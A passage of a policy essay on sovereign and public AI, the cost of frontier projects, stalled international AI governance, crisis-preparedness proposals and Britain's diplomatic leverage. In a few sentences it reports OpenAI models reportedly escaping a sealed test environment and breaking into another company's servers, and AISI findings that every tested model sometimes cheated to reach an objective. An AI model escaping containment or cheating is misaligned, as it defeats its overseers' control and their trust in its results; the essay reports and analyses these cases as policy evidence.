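Specialising is hard to copy. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the chapter's other example, has operated since 1987, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. They call Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for around $500 million, a major strategic loss and want governments to have the power to block such sales. But DeepMind might have achieved much less without Google's money and computers, and founders who cannot sell to foreign buyers may start their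 companies abroad.

Alignment worked for the UAE because it had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with. Few countries have all three. The paper recommends written guarantees of access and enough domestic expertise to change course. This is sensible, but a guarantee offers little protection if the stronger country ignores it.

Hedging has become easier because governments can adapt several open-weight models without depending on one company. According to the Chatham House chapter on dependencies, foreign open-source models are significantly better for hedging than foreign proprietary ones, though they can still leave a country dependent on others.

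Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, also concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against trying to be self-sufficient.

### National interest and public interest

Sovereign AI can serve the public, but its definition does not require it to. A government decides what the national interest is, and the UAE's rulers do not answer to voters. The Public AI Network overlooked the same problem in 2024 when it listed Falcon, a model from an Abu Dhabi government institute, as a public model. Falcon does not appear to meet the network's own condition of ultimate public control.

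Democratic countries can fall short as well. ASML gives the Dutch government bargaining power but doesn't provide citizens with an AI service. State support for a company like Mistral may benefit the wider economy, but Tan and colleagues point out that it brings no public accountability. Sieker and colleagues argue more broadly that sovereign AI strategies often copy the priorities of the dominant companies. Governments spend heavily on computing power and assume that public benefits will follow.

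Krasodomski had set a stricter standard in 2023, when he wrote that the use of AI in areas from warfare to housing "must be publicly accountable". The 2026 paper treats public trust mainly as something a country needs for people to adopt its AI, and the Chatham House conclusion states the aim as developing and deploying AI in the national interest.

The two positions are compatible if an elected government attaches public conditions to its spending. For example, it could reserve time on a national supercomputer for public services and researchers, or require any model it pays for to be open. The paper's recommendations on shared procurement and common standards would help, but they are mostly about bargaining power.

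### The objection from scale

Critics of public AI have long pointed to the gap in spending. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024, $9.3 billion into Chinese AI and $4.5 billion into British AI, according to Chatham House. The EU's €20 billion investment in AI Factories is about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate. Private investment is an imperfect guide to a country's strength in AI, since China attracted only about twice as much as Britain and is still one of the two AI superpowers. Even so, no middle power is spending nearly as much as the United States.

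According to Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns, and allies lost access as a side effect. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argued that if frontier AI determines economic and military power, and Washington is unreliable, a country that wants sovereignty must help build a frontier model of its own. He dismissed anything less as "sovereignty theatre".

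Leicht estimated the cost at $500 billion over four years and stressed that this was a rough guide. More than half, $275–300 billion, would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures to keep voters' support, which he compared to bribes.

Spread over four years, the total is roughly half of one per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members he considers most likely. They could afford it, but they would have to commit the money before knowing whether the project would work, and it would depend on American chips whose export the US government could block.

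Leicht rejects the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, a second-rate one will not give a country what it needs, and if the United States keeps selling them, the country would do better to import them. This is persuasive for military power, where second place may be worth little, but less so for a hospital or a tax office. An older model under local control could keep those services running through the kind of sudden cut-off he describes. Leicht accepts that such models provide secure access for uses that don't need the frontier. Those uses probably include a large share of public services.

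He doesn't expect the $500 billion project to happen either. He told Tom Reed in an interview that he would rather see allies join the US-led supply chain, for instance by trading data-centre capacity for access to models. Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Their argument is close to Krasodomski's concern with state capacity, but it doesn't include public ownership.

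The record of publicly funded models supports Leicht's 2026 claim that middle powers had spent years failing to get close to the frontier. Tan and colleagues thought a $30 million public model could not meaningfully challenge the leading companies. Over 60 countries have published AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with dedicated computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

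Public laboratories have done better at work that companies tend to neglect. Spain's Alia, which Sieker and colleagues praise for its openness, supports Spanish and the country's co-official languages. Singapore's SEA-LION covers Southeast Asian languages that have little training data. Tan and colleagues saw "a bit of traction" in the public sector for national laboratories such as Switzerland's.

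These are real achievements, but there is little evidence that many people use the models, and they can't improve public access unless people use them. Sieker and colleagues still want at least one fully open-source model that is nearly as capable as the best proprietary systems. Building one would incur many of the costs Leicht describes. Most governments would get more for their money by adapting existing open-weight models and hiring people who can make them work in public services.

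## How AI should be governed across borders

A government that runs its own models is still exposed to everyone else's, and the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese. Krasodomski took up this problem in his introduction to a 2024 collection he wrote with colleagues, arguing that AI governance was short of incentives, resources, coordination and representation. Democracies, he wrote, had mostly "retreated into their comfortable roles as regulators and rule-makers". He feared that only autocracies would then have state-backed AI, and that democracies would fail to demand technology that met their own standards.

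He also called for new treaties and institutions, which are rules too, so his complaint was probably that rules are not enough. Two contributors to the collection described what such treaties and institutions might look like. Thomas Schneider discussed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, intended partly as a model for countries outside Europe. Elliot Jones examined proposals for an international laboratory for AI safety research. He pointed out that it would need privileged access to companies' models, and that voluntary promises of access might mean little without legal force.

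### Why cooperation is stuck

Krasodomski's later work focuses on the lack of incentives. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that better summits will not produce binding agreements, because the main players want different things. The United States can regulate its companies at home whenever it likes and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Middle powers are less keen on strict rules because they worry about losing access to the best models. The United Nations works by consensus and risks settling for a text weak enough for everyone to sign.

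The four authors also compare company spending with regulators' budgets. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), £100 million over two years. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since inspecting a model costs far less than building data centres. A more serious problem is that most regulators cannot compel companies to disclose how they train and test their models, so they rely on what companies volunteer.

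### Crisis as an opening

Wilkinson and her co-authors conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. They borrow the idea of a "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock that holds public attention. Such a shock shortens the time for making decisions and weakens the people who would normally block those decisions. The opportunity for rapid progress ends as attention moves on.

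What governments do with a crisis depends on whether they see it as a shared threat, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests align for long enough. The authors compare three past crises.

| Crisis | Conditions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the losses spread, and central banks could act quickly | The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
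| WannaCry, 2017 | Malicious software locked over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but the fix was simple and Britain had a new cyber security centre | Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, with little change internationally |
| COVID-19 | Countries disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything | A pandemic agreement whose key guidance is missing or non-binding |

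The authors use the financial crisis to argue for the value of existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, for example, replaced an earlier forum, so governments did not have to start from nothing. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, and the authors warn that the same could happen with AI.

WannaCry supports a narrower lesson, that experts could coordinate informally because the problem was technical and limited. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and an independent researcher stopped it from spreading by registering a web domain. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit it with clarifying that states should not target services such as hospitals. But their footnote dates the UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace to 2015, two years before WannaCry. At most, the attack gave states a reason to take existing norms more seriously.

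The paper does not welcome a crisis, acknowledges that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and declines to define what good governance of AI would be. It calls its approach "explicitly second-best" to governments and companies reaching agreement in advance.

### What to prepare

Their most distinctive recommendation is an "off-the-shelf" agreement. States would settle its scope, language and main obligations before a crisis, divide the rest into modules, and activate those that fit when a crisis came. Crossing pre-agreed red lines would trigger particular responses. For instance, if somebody used AI to design a biological weapon, states would have to start reporting threats to one another.

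The other main preparations are:

- AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies, with the money and political backing to perform it, and could host rapid-response teams from allied countries.
- Governments would define emergency powers in advance, with clear triggers, judicial limits and public scrutiny.
- Companies would build in ways to interrupt dangerous outputs or shut models down, and would share information about failures with governments.
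- Officials would set up back-channels like the hotline between Washington and Moscow that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and rehearse their response together.

The draft agreement lets states postpone questions of enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they decide to bring it into force, but those questions are causing the deadlock now. The authors' model for it, the 2016 Kigali Amendment on a group of powerful greenhouse gases, also complicates their thesis. The United States had led work on a draft years earlier, and countries adopted the amendment once their political positions aligned, without needing a sudden disaster.

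A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Any emergency plan that relies on shutdowns would therefore fail to cover a large and growing part of the market.

### Would a crisis help?

Of the three cases, only the financial crisis clearly led to lasting international rules. The authors chose the cases to contrast different kinds of response, so the cases cannot show how often crises lead to agreement. The authors also name climate change as a crisis that has produced inadequate commitments.

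Their own analysis suggests that an AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic. They found that cooperation fails when countries dispute the origin of a crisis, treat expertise as political and have someone to blame. Yet they start from a world where trust in experts has fallen, companies hold most of the evidence and the two leading powers are rivals. If an American or Chinese company had made the model that failed, the other country would have an obvious culprit.

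Secrecy is another danger. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which the authors credit with breaking a deadlock on nuclear safety, became public only after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. An AI failure inside a company's data centre might leave nothing for a neighbouring country to detect. Crises can also produce bad law. The September 2001 attacks, which the authors also cite as a precedent, brought closer security cooperation but also led to the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Congress voted to end in 2015.

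The prediction that a crisis will lead governments to cooperate is therefore weak, but the case for preparing for one is much stronger. Hotlines, incident reports and well-defined emergency powers would limit the harm from an accident even if no treaty followed. They would also be useful if governments reached agreement without a crisis.

### Who may have AI and what it does

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (July 2026) criticised AI policy on different grounds, arguing that governments were debating who could have AI and neglecting what it did. Krasodomski's authorship is unconfirmed, so the comment is safer evidence of thinking at Chatham House than of his own view.

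The Chinese model Kimi K3 could compete with the leading American models, and its developer had promised to publish the weights. The US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. In the same month, OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment and broke into another company's servers. Chatham House pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would not have affected an American model running on American chips in an American data centre. The new US approval windows for models would not have helped either, because they were voluntary and the incident happened before an audit would have begun.

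The comment opposed any British ban on Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would do the most harm to start-ups that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. The comment cited an estimate from the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly argued that restrictions will not fully stop valuable models and chips from spreading, and that restricting a model just before its release does not slow development. It also noted that OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request. In March, Wilkinson and her co-authors had written that the government preferred to shield the industry from any regulation. Within months, it had moved towards national controls, but not international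 ones.

The distinction between access to a model and its behaviour is useful but incomplete, because access affects behaviour. Someone with the weights can remove safeguards that a hosted service would enforce. Keeping Chinese models legal is good for competition, but Britain would still need to test them and restrict their use in sensitive systems.

Britain has an advantage in testing. The July comment cites AISI research in which every model tested, wherever it came from, would sometimes cheat to achieve an objective. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes finding vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. The expert effort needed to get round the safeguards against certain malicious requests differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Governments need this kind of information about a model's behaviour, and they cannot get it from the developer's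 nationality. But Jones warned in 2024 that a testing body that relies on voluntary access can examine only what companies agree to show it, and this also applies to AISI.

### Krasodomski on loss of control

In 2023 Krasodomski argued for public AI on the grounds of legitimacy and state capacity. In 2024 he attributed talk of a threat to human survival to "AI prophets" and observed that headline-grabbing warnings of existential risk had "somewhat faded", but he expected serious upheaval in economies, societies and security.

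By March 2026 Krasodomski and his co-authors had listed loss of control over an AI system among the crises that governments should prepare for, alongside financial collapse and the misuse of autonomous weapons. In September he urged people to take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously. In December he wanted Britain to pursue guardrails to prevent loss of control.

Krasodomski's emphasis has shifted from reporting other people's fears to treating the danger as a reason for diplomacy. AI advanced a great deal in the meantime, so he may have been responding to new evidence rather than reconsidering the old. He has been more consistent in his suspicion of the companies. In 2023 he objected to giving them an equal place in negotiations, and in September he cautioned about entrenched American laboratories and rivalry with China.

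### Slowing AI and the contest with China

The September dispute began with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

Amodei has also long argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt and no way to persuade them to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, partly through export controls on chips,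 while taking care to avoid catastrophe. In his September essay, he again warned that refraining from building AI altogether "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Anthropic gave a fuller reason in May, arguing that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. The company therefore ranked Chinese leadership in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) summarised the company's proposal that the United States could secure a lasting advantage through 2028 if it closed the loopholes that help China catch up.

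A country can slow AI development and stay ahead if its lead is large enough. A year's lead leaves time for safety work, while a lead of a few weeks does not. But every measure to widen the lead gives Beijing another reason to doubt that the slowdown is about safety.

China's state-backed Global Times drew that conclusion within two days. Its editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) alleged that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance, since they were still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares. A commercial motive is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the risks are real. President Xi Jinping had left more room for talks than the newspaper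 did. In July he called for AI to remain under human control and promised cooperation through a new international organisation, which the Chatham House comment regarded as itself a competitive move.

Amodei's case for a lead has weaknesses too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Anthropic's argument about repression doesn't depend on military domination, but an American lead would not prevent a government from using a second-best model to watch its own citizens.

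In a letter published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it a "grave danger". The Cold War suggests that such language doesn't rule out negotiation. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

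Amodei and Krasodomski's team largely agree that verification is the larger obstacle. Amodei saw no meaningful enforcement mechanism, and the March paper said China could not accept the necessary inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, because several laboratories in several countries would need to agree. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* replied that the difficulty of enforcing a slowdown may be as hard to predict as the difficulty of avoiding misaligned AI. That uncertainty is a fair reason to try to develop verification methods before deciding that they cannot work.

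### Does Britain have the leverage?

Krasodomski's December proposal depends on Britain persuading both the United States and China. The government had already chosen a similar course on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made human control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

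The G20 presidency gives Britain influence over the agenda of a forum that includes both powers, and AISI gives it technical credibility. The March paper adds that middle powers can offer neutral venues, hold swing votes and control parts of the supply chain. Britain had an opening with Beijing as early as October 2024, when *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) recommended that the foreign secretary use a visit to discuss frontier AI. But the G20 works by consensus, so either power can block a text. When G20 leaders first met, in November 2008, their economies were already suffering shared losses, and AI has not yet caused comparable ones.

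Britain's position at home is also weak. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that Britain founded its safety institute and hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 but chose not to regulate the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by December 2026 ministers were still putting international agreement ahead of dedicated domestic legislation. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

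The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues for the opposite order, in which Britain passes its own law first and uses it to lead internationally. This is more convincing, because ministers will find it hard to ask the US or China for commitments that Britain has not made itself. A legal right to test models would also make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill. However, companies may respond by releasing their models late in Britain, or not at all.

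Allies would make that less likely. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate. Even together, these countries might have limited influence over the United States. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, argued in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe would have to follow America's lead.

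Incident reporting is probably Britain's best chance of an agreement. A government can report a dangerous failure without handing over model weights, so reporting avoids the kind of inspection that the March paper said China could not accept. A convention adopted after Chernobyl sets a precedent by requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Independent safety checks would be much harder to agree on, because they would require letting inspectors in.
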